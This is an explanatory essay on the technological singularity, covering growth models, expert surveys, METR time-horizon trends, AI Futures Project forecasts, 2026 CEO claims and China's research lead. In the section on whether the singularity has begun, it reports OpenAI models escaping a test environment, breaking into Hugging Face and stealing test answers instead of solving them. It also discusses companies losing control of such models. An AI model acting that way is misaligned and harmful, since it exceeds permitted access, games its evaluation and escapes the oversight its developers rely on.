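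The recent slowdown is the hardest point to interpret. Someone who believes in one accelerating curve can point to earlier slow periods, though Roodman thinks it hard to know whether this one is permanent or a pause of a century or so. Someone who believes in separate growth modes sees no slowdown, because growth within a mode is steady. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* accepts either reading of the historical record. If there is one curve, growth should already be speeding up again, whereas with separate modes it could stay at 3% for decades and then jump with very little warning in the statistics.

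### Could AI restore the feedback?

Roodman gives an example of how the feedback works. Imagine an economy with one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double the workers, machines and skills, which doubles output. If they also double the technology, each of those inputs becomes twice as productive, and output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so all four rise from 2 to 6 and output rises to 36. Output has then grown fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have gone 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

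Technology makes growth accelerate in the example, but people have to produce that technology, and their number grows with output. In the real world, population stopped keeping up with output. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) that this is why growth left the hyperbolic path. More people had meant more inventions, which fed more people, until richer families began having fewer children. He suggested that AI could restore this feedback by turning money directly into researchers. Alexander labelled the essay "very speculative" and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

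Economists have a more formal version. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), examines whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year. In standard growth models, it typically does once machines can substitute very effectively for workers. More capital then produces more output, which is reinvested in more capital, and a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

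This argument is the best reply to anyone who thinks the failure of the 1960 formula settles the matter, because it explains both why the acceleration stopped and how it might restart. It assumes that AI can do essentially all the work that matters. If machines do nine tenths of a research project and people have to do the rest, the supply of people still limits how fast the project goes. It also assumes that more output can buy more AI systems to do research, which requires chips, electricity and factories as well as money.

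The reply also assumes that research doesn't get harder too quickly, which recent history gives some reason to doubt. The world has more than twice as many people as in 1960, and many more scientists, yet growth hasn't sped up. One explanation is that discoveries get harder to make, so keeping growth steady takes more and more researchers. If so, growth could still accelerate, because AI researchers could multiply far faster than human ones, but it would take more of them.

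The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the explosion in these models comes from an assumption. Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to some power α, and people reinvest a fixed share of output. If α is above 1, output reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Ord's growth laws. If α is exactly 1, growth stays steady, and if α is lower, growth eventually dies away. The foundation calls this a knife-edge and regards diminishing returns, which correspond to α below 1, as perhaps the most basic principle in economics.

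That is a strong argument against an infinity but a weaker one against a very large boom. If α is 0.9, capital has to grow a thousandfold before its growth rate falls by half. An α slightly above 1 may also have little dramatic effect for a long time. Starting from 3% growth, the model reaches infinity in 67 years if α is 1.5, in about 330 years if it is 1.1, and in more than 3,000 years if it is 1.01. Steady growth in this model requires an α of exactly 1. Roodman similarly argues that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth.

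Even if AI restores the feedback, the historical growth curves can't be used to predict when, because they describe how fast growth accelerated when the feedback worked through human population growth. Roodman considers AI the most plausible channel for another growth explosion, but his median date of 2047 comes from extending the curve as if the feedback had never stopped. It contains no information about when AI could take over research, which would have to be estimated from evidence about AI itself.

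All these curves also describe the world as a whole. Von Foerster and colleagues chose world population partly to reduce the effect of local fluctuations and migration. The economic models cover the whole world also because a discovery made in one country can raise productivity in all the others. Roodman notes that part of recent world growth comes from countries such as China catching up with richer ones. A country can therefore grow quickly for decades by adopting what others have invented, without world growth accelerating.

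## What expert surveys and AI forecasters put a date on

Evidence about AI itself comes mainly from surveys of researchers and from trends in what AI systems can do. Most of the resulting forecasts are dates for machines that can do human work, or for the automation of one kind of work, such as programming, though people often quote them as dates for the singularity. An intelligence explosion would be a further event, and many of the forecasts don't estimate how much later it would come.

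### What AI Impacts asked researchers

In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked authors from two major machine-learning conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. It defined this as achieved "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that nobody used would still count.

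The combined answers gave a 50% chance by about 2060, assuming that nothing seriously disrupts science. A year later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) put the question to a larger group of 2,778 researchers, and the date moved to 2047. In answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024, it was 2042. The date came 18 years closer in about two and a half years, so the respondents had not foreseen how fast the field would advance, and 2042 may be out of date too.

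The wording of the question matters even more. AI Impacts asked some participants about occupations instead of tasks. It defines "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The two should be close together, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the gap as a framing effect and adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. Such optimism would make the dates too early, but it can't explain a 69-year gap between two questions in the same survey.

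### A panel and a forecasting site

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047.

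People can easily leave out the condition when they quote the 2050 figure. The experts gave the condition an 80% chance, and AGI by 2050 a 50% chance if it holds, so their answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, which implies an unconditional chance of 60%. A straight line between 40% in 2050 and 60% in 2065 reaches 50% at about 2057. This date is rough because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

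The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A superintelligence that a company built and kept for its own use would not meet the definition. The panelists were also forecasting whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from whether it does. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post about the panel, objects to treating forecasts of what panelists will say as plain probabilities of the event.

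Another question in the same survey comes closer to Vinge's singularity. The panelists rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale whose top level is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave that level an 11% chance.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two well-known AGI questions. In late July 2026, the forecasters' combined prediction was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The weaker system must pass a typed conversation test, pass tests of language and school mathematics, and learn an old Atari game. The stronger one must also pass a longer and more hostile conversation test, write programs and assemble a model car. A system could do all of this without being good at AI research.

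*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that all five groups of forecasters it examined had moved their dates for AGI closer in recent years. It considered none of the groups especially reliable.

### METR's time horizon

Other forecasters start from a measurement. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. The systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find each system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. When METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model was about 110 minutes.

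A time horizon of 110 minutes refers to tasks that would take a person 110 minutes, not to how long an AI system can work before it fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the systems usually finish several times faster than people. Results also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

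METR first reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later update, puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for recent models, or tenfold growth in a year. The growth has looked exponential. METR also tried fitting a hyperbola to the data up to March 2025, but it fit much worse than an exponential.

### From a trend to a date

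To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to decide how long the horizon must be. The AI Futures Project, the group behind a widely read 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, used this method to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the required horizon at one year of human work with an 80% chance of success. He lowered it from three years because of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

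In May 2026, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A working year is about 2,000 hours, roughly 645 times as long, so reaching it would take a little over nine doublings. The table shows when that would happen if the horizon kept doubling at a steady rate from May 2026.

| Doubling time | One year of work | Three years of work |
|---|---|---|
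| 3.5 months | Early 2029 | Mid-2029 |
| 4 months | Mid-2029 | End of 2029 |
| 7 months | Late 2031 | Late 2032 |

In April, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. A forecaster who assumes that the doubling time will keep shrinking can get an earlier date than those in the table. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that people disagree strongly about how much it will shrink, and that there may be no finite horizon long enough for an automated coder.

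The group therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain over their unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to 20 times the unaided speed. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 21 months and gives May 2028. He considered 4% roughly the lowest plausible speed-up for the present, and starting from there gives the spring of 2030.

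### Why the measure reached its ceiling

By early 2026 the best systems could do so many of METR's tasks that too few hard ones were left to show where they would start to fail. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

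METR published its response, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. When METR had AI systems design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks allow the tests to measure more capable systems, but they don't establish how well scores on tasks a computer can check predict performance on research that can't be checked that way.

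The horizon depends heavily on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with the horizon on METR's tasks, the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies. A 20-fold increase is just over four doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, choosing the easy-to-check tasks would bring a forecast forward by nearly a year and a half.

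Redwood did not think the gap for company work was growing quickly. Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's AI could do with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, dates for the automation of research based on METR's chart are too early, even if the chart is accurate for the tasks it covers.

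### The November revision

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast sharply on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They reach this milestone when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It is harder to reach than the automated coder, and Lifland's previous median for it was about 2030. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. That milestone is close to what Vinge meant by superhuman intelligence, and his range runs to 2030.

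Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then kept only that model's simulations that matched the estimate, and got a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But a result with such a low probability under the model is also a reason to doubt the model, and they had not worked out where it went wrong.

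Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought too much was missing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed that dates should move closer but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

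The table compares the events and conditions behind the main dates.

| Who | Event | Condition | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
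| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | None | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Not clearly stated | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Not clearly stated | Mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

Until August, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a later arrival would not show that they were wrong if companies or governments had held AI back.

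### How long from human-level AI to an explosion?

AI Impacts also asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence. In 2022 it presented an argument much like Good's, that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that within five years this feedback could make progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". The median respondent thought there was an "about even" chance that this was broadly correct, and 54% thought it at least that likely. In 2023 a majority again gave it at least an about even chance. Because the argument says only that progress "could" speed up that much, it is easier to accept than a forecast that it will.

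Two other questions in the 2022 survey asked about the interval directly. The table gives the median answers.

| After high-level machine intelligence arrives | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

A straight line between the answers in the second row reaches 50% after about 24 years, which added to 2042 gives 2066 for machines vastly better than people. This calculation combines two surveys and is only approximate, but it shows that quoting 2042 as the researchers' date for the singularity could be wrong by decades. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, earlier found a similar pattern. Their respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040–2050, then a 10% chance of superintelligence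 within two more years and 75% within thirty.

Kurzweil also dates the two events separately, predicting human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter gap. Its original scenario went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed, and calculated that at this rate the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

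In the project's model, AI systems speed up the research that improves them, and the time from an automated coder to AI that beats top experts depends on how strong that feedback is. In August the group slowed the feedback somewhat, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, allowed for unknown delays by making the interval at least six months in a quarter of his simulations. He also capped it at two, five or ten years in some simulations and left it uncapped in others.

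Researchers outside the project disagree about whether an intelligence explosion would happen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about whether recursive self-improvement is possible and when it might happen.

Two forecasters can agree on when AGI will arrive but disagree on when superintelligence will, because they expect different intervals between the two. Suppose both expect AGI at the start of 2042 and think superintelligence requires AI systems to become about a thousand times as capable at research, which takes ten doublings. They also agree that the first doubling takes four years. One forecaster thinks each doubling of research ability halves the time to the next. The other thinks research gets harder as fast as the researchers improve, so every doubling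 takes four years.

| Doublings after AGI | Each takes half as long as the last | Each takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 2 | 2048 | 2050 |
| 3 | 2049 | 2054 |
| 5 | Late 2049 | 2062 |
| 10 | 2050 | 2082 |

Their dates for superintelligence are 32 years apart, although they agree about everything up to 2046. They could not settle the disagreement with any survey or trend that ends with AGI. They would need to know how quickly research gets harder, the question about returns that Chalmers and Yudkowsky left open.

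## The claim that the singularity has already begun

Forecasters disagreed about when the singularity would come, but the heads of three leading AI companies used the word to describe the present. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2026 that people were already in the singularity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said people were in its foothills.

### What the three said

Musk made his best-known statement on Moonshots, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The Singju Post (2026) dates its transcript 6 January, but Musk refers to 2026 as "next year", so he must have spoken in 2025. The co-host, Dave Blundin, remarked that AI improving itself makes the future impossible to predict. Musk replied that "it's called singularity for a reason" and that he didn't know what happens after the event horizon. When Diamandis asked for his timeline, Musk answered, "We're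 in the singularity." A moment later he said he expected AGI in 2026, so on his account the singularity had started before AGI arrived.

His wording then went back and forth. Electrek (2026) quotes him as saying early in the year that "2026 is the year of the Singularity". On 31 January he reacted to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by posting "Just the very early stages of the singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he guessed that people would find themselves in the singularity and still have "a long way to go". In late July he returned to "We are in the Singularity" in a post on X. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes a slightly longer version from about the same time that begins "AI is already superhuman at many things".

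In the last lines of Google's annual developer conference on 19 May, Hassabis said, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he and his colleagues had debated whether to include the line. Hassabis explained the timing by pointing to AI agents becoming useful, AI coding starting to work properly, and parts of science and mathematics speeding up. He was more careful at Stanford a month later, saying that people would realize in ten years' time that they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

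Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment" in an episode of the podcast Relentless released on 25 July. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) reports that he also recalled talking about such a moment with colleagues over lunch, not very seriously, and that he expected it to be "hugely positive". A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

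Altman had already said something similar in June 2025. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* said that humanity was past the event horizon and close to building digital superintelligence, and that the experience was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Fortune (2025) notes that he was not yet claiming fully automated self-improvement. The moment he announced in July 2026 therefore came at least a year after the event horizon he had announced before. He may have meant two different events, but he didn't explain what had changed in between.

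### Did any of them define it?

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI companies, argued that everyone making this claim could be ignored because, as far as he knew, none of them had defined "singularity." He wrote that nobody except him had even asked them to.

Hassabis did say how he interprets the term, telling Albergotti that the singularity "means the era that we're in", but this is hardly a definition, since it would be true whatever the era was like. Musk came closer to one when he connected the word with being unable to see past an event horizon, which is roughly how Vinge used it. LaPresse (2026) also reports that Musk described the singularity as an irreversible point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Marcus says that Altman's 2025 essay never defines the term, and he seems to be right.

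The more useful complaint, in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*, is that neither Hassabis nor Altman named a threshold for deciding whether the singularity has begun. Without one, it is hard to say what observation would prove them wrong.

Journalists then defined the term themselves. Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Zahn described it as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, and Tom's Hardware took Altman to be invoking Good's argument. Altman may have meant any of these, but each is much more specific than what the reports quote him as saying.

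*Have we reached the AI singularity?* in The Week reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk about the singularity and about AI gaining consciousness as speculative and "made up". The singularity and AI consciousness are separate issues. Vinge did write about computers that might "wake up", but Good's argument requires only machines that are good at designing machines, whether or not they feel anything.

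### Could people have crossed the horizon without noticing?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more sympathetic. The Week reports that he compared the singularity to falling into a black hole and crossing the event horizon without noticing any change. He thought it might be impossible to know exactly when people had entered it.

If nobody can notice the crossing, then life looking normal is weak evidence that the singularity hasn't begun. But Altman and Musk can't have noticed the crossing either, so they would need other evidence that it had taken place.

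Nothing that crosses a black hole's horizon can come back out. The nearest equivalent for AI would be that people had lost the ability to stop or reverse its development. Musk seems to believe something like this. He said on Moonshots that he used to advise slowing AI down, but had concluded that he couldn't stop it and might as well take part. That is a judgment about companies and governments rather than about what the machines can do, and others in the industry hadn't given up. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development for a time, which suggests that the world doesn't quite have that option yet.

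Marcus thinks that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and keep going mainly out of greed. The Hugging Face break-in complicates both sides' arguments. The models stole the answers to a cybersecurity test from Hugging Face's production database instead of solving the exercises. Marcus objects that a person at OpenAI had launched the test with the usual safeguards off, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the attack. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that the models were pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

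But OpenAI could only do so once it knew about the attack. In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at Cambridge, says the attack went on for several days before the company realized its model had reached the open internet. He expects more capable models to be better at getting around an off switch. So the incident is good evidence that companies can lose control of a model for a while, but weak evidence of a singularity, because the models were no more capable when the attack ended than when it began.

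### Does it matter that a model can't change itself?

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, based a general argument on this last observation in an article in DT Next. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training sets and which stay fixed afterwards. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To get a smarter model, a company has to do another training run, with new data that people have selected, tens of thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) summarizes the point as AI not yet being able to learn while running or make itself smarter.

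They are right about how these models work, but their conclusion doesn't follow, at least for Good's kind of singularity. Good's argument requires a machine that can design a better machine, not one that alters itself while running. Suppose a model with fixed weights invents a training method, writes the code and chooses the data for a second model, which is better at all of this and does the same for a third. This is the chain Good described, even though none of the models has changed its own weights. Similarly, human engineers have built machines that are better than they are at arithmetic without changing their own brains.

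Fixed weights do affect the speed of improvement. If every improvement has to wait for a new model, the length of a training run, which Ord calls the generation time, limits how many rounds fit into a year. Fixed weights may also make the AI a worse designer. Bostrom compared working with current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Such a researcher can't develop a sense of which experiments tend to fail, except through notes or by training a successor. These are reasons to expect a slower process, but they don't rule out an explosion.

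Riemer and Peter's second argument is a more serious problem for I. J. Good's defenders. They accept that AI models already help improve AI systems, by generating training data and by writing and running code, but they say that people start each of these loops. Axios gives a similar account of the industry in August 2026, in which people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, and full recursive self-improvement hasn't happened.

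Even so, "people start every loop" covers very different delays. A manager might take five minutes to approve a training run, or a team might take three months to work out what to try next. To judge whether an intelligence explosion has begun, one would want to know how much of the work still has to wait for people.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic reported that, by its own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026. The company also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

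Arithmetic shows that the two findings are consistent. In a simple model, research is a series of tasks done one after another. AI finishes some of them instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. If AI takes over 26%, the remaining 74% still takes as long as before, so the whole project goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Greatest possible speed-up |
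|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

This calculation is only a rough guide, because it treats work that AI leads as finished instantly and leaves out the help AI can give with work that people lead. But it shows why a company can hand over a quarter of its research and see only a modest change in pace. It also shows why most of the possible speed-up comes from handing over the last few tasks, since going from 95% to 99% adds far more than going from nothing to 80%.

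METR estimated that by October Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This gives some support to the claim that the singularity has begun, but the estimate relies on Anthropic's own measure of capability, so it isn't fully independent evidence. If the estimate is right, the feedback that Good described is now large enough to matter at one company.

Doubling the speed of research still wouldn't amount to an intelligence explosion. If AI made research twice as fast and the speed then stayed there, progress would be faster but wouldn't keep accelerating. It would take several successive measurements of research speed to show whether the returns diminish from one round of AI improvement to the next.

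Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that progress on real research tasks lags well behind METR's trend, which is a reason for doubt. He and METR looked at different companies and different quantities, so both could be right. AI might greatly speed up the parts of research that a computer can check, such as coding, while the parts that call for judgment limit the overall pace.

Tom's Hardware argues more directly against an explosion, saying that capability per unit of computing should be climbing steeply, whereas OpenAI's figures show the cost of capability rising. OpenAI told investors that its spending on running its models rose fourfold in 2025 and that its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%. These figures don't really show that capability is getting more expensive, because a company's total bill can rise when more people use its models or use them for longer tasks, even while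 each task gets cheaper. The same article mentions a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found 23 of 26 known software flaws. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, matched that score for less money per run, although it was allowed three attempts.

On Moonshots, Musk said he expected AI to improve about tenfold a year for the foreseeable future, through better algorithms, better computers and bigger budgets. That would be extraordinarily fast, but a steady tenfold a year is exponential growth, which never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", which is more accurate on this point.

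Investors and researchers are behaving as if AI might become able to improve itself. According to Axios, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine-learning research and to try the system first on its own AI designs. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, went to OpenAI to lead work on recursive self-improvement. These moves suggest that well-informed people think such self-improvement is possible, but they are weak evidence that it has already happened, because there would be less reason to found a company to automate AI research if somebody had already done so.

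### By Good's, Vinge's and Kurzweil's definitions

Good's ultraintelligent machine has to far surpass people at *every* intellectual activity. Musk claimed only that AI is superhuman at "many things", which has long been true of computers. He gave an example on Moonshots, saying that one laptop with a spreadsheet can outperform a skyscraper full of people calculating by hand. In the same conversation, he wished he could hand chip design over to AI and said that AI couldn't do rocket engineering yet. Both are design work, the activity Good cared about most.

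That was in late 2025, and the models have improved since. OpenAI says that Astra, a later model, has solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Marcus has a list of ten things that AI as good as the best people should be able to do, taken from a bet he made 18 months earlier. In the summer of 2026, he counted at most two that current AI could manage. OpenAI reported its own successes and Marcus chose and scored his own list, so neither is a neutral judge. But Good's definition is so demanding that a few clear failures are enough to show that current AI does not meet it. Altman's forecast is consistent with this. Al Jazeera reports that in 2025 he expected AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas by 2030.

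Riemer and Peter would object to the comparison. They say there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are both climbing, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do. This unevenness is a good reason to deny that Good's machine exists today, but a weaker reason to deny that an intelligence explosion could start, because AI might be bad at many things and still be very good at AI research.

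For Vinge, the singularity begins when minds greater than human start to drive progress, and the old models of human affairs then stop working. In a similar definition quoted by Al Jazeera, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a point at which AI transforms civilization in ways people can't control or predict, most likely by rapidly designing its own successors. "We aren't there yet," he said, though he agreed with Hassabis that we are in the foothills.

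The company heads still make dated forecasts about technology, which nobody inside the singularity could do with any confidence on the strong version of Vinge's claim. Musk said that he didn't know what came after the event horizon, but he also predicted that Tesla's robots would be better than any human surgeon in about four years, and that by 2030 AI would exceed the intelligence of all people combined. In his 2025 essay, Altman forecast that AI systems would probably find novel insights in 2026 and that useful robots might follow in 2027. These forecasts may turn out to be wrong, but people were getting technology forecasts wrong long before AI existed. Electrek notes that Musk had earlier predicted AGI by 2025 and moved the date to 2026 when it didn't arrive.

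The answer is clearest under the definition Kurzweil gave in 2024. He defines the singularity as the event in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud, and he still expects it in about 2045. Marcus is right that this hasn't happened.

The claim is strongest under Kurzweil's older definition. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his 2005 description of the singularity as a future period of change so fast and deep that it transforms everything from business models to "the cycle of human life, including death itself". A period can begin without a single event to mark it, and Hassabis seems to mean something close to this by an era.

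But most of that transformation is still to come. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the AI companies could take much longer to change daily life, because firms have to reorganize their work and governments have to build expertise. Hassabis's own prediction, that AGI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, is also about the future. Someone who says in 2026 that such a period has begun is therefore mostly forecasting the years that follow. If AI progress stalled in 2027 and life went on much as before, hardly anyone would look back on 2026 as the start of the singularity.

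## Claims that one country is reaching the singularity

Musk, Altman and Hassabis described the singularity as something happening to everyone. Last Futurist's *The Technological Singularity will Begin in China* (2023), an essay in an email newsletter, ties it to China. The author, a Canadian living in Taiwan, expected China to stop copying other countries' technology and become the leading innovator in about 2032. China would then be "fully dominant" by the middle of the century, when "the great convergence of technological progress" was due. The author also thought that if AGI arrived this century, it would probably arrive in China and not at OpenAI or another big American company.

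The essay never defines the singularity, and the "great convergence" is the closest it comes to describing an event. The author says the claim is not new but doesn't name anyone else who has made it.

### The report behind the prediction

Most of the evidence in the essay comes from a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) is based on 2.2 million research papers in 44 fields, from vaccines to aircraft engines. For each field, it counts how many of the most highly cited 10% of papers from the previous five years came from each country. China came first in 37 fields and the United States in the other seven. In advanced aircraft engines, China had 48% of the highly cited papers, about four times as many as the next country.

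By ASPI's measure, a country can therefore lead a field such as aircraft engines without having built a good one. ASPI (2024) says the tracker's purpose "is not to assess the current state of play", and treats the counts as a guide to what a country may be able to do later. The tracker doesn't yet cover patents, but ASPI says on its FAQ page, *Research*, that it is working on adding them.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Gaida and colleagues wrote of "a sometimes stunning lead in high-impact research". A news report on the website of the Australian broadcaster SBS left out "sometimes", described a "stunning lead" in 37 of 44 technologies, and mentioned research only afterwards. The newsletter's author copied the report's sentence about the lead and concluded that the singularity would begin in China.

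The author also used two slides from a 2022 report on the state of AI, which showed how quickly China's output of AI papers was growing. But the author conceded that China led in quantity, "not necessarily the quality".

### Why a lead in research isn't a runaway

ASPI's figures have moved further in China's favour since then. The last row of the table comes from *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article on The Strategist, the institute's commentary site.

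| Years of papers | Leading country | Fields it led |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | United States | 60 of 64 |
| 2018–2022 (the 2023 report) | China | 37 of 44 |
| 2019–2023 | China | 57 of 64 |
| 2021–2025 | China | 69 of 74 |

The first row is a problem for the essay because the United States led 94% of the fields in 2003–2007, slightly more than China does now, and no singularity began there. A fair reply would be that AI wasn't ready in 2007, but then the singularity depends on what AI can do, and the research rankings indicate at most where it would happen.

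A ranking can't show runaway growth, because it has a ceiling. A country can lead at most all 74 fields and write at most 100% of the papers. In early 2026 ASPI put China's share of high-impact research on aircraft engines at about 75%, up from almost nothing in 2005, so that share can grow by at most about another third.

ASPI reasonably uses shares because the world's research output has grown exponentially since the late 17th century, which would hide the differences between countries. But shares leave out the growth needed to judge whether progress is speeding up. China's share could have risen just as fast while research as a whole slowed down.

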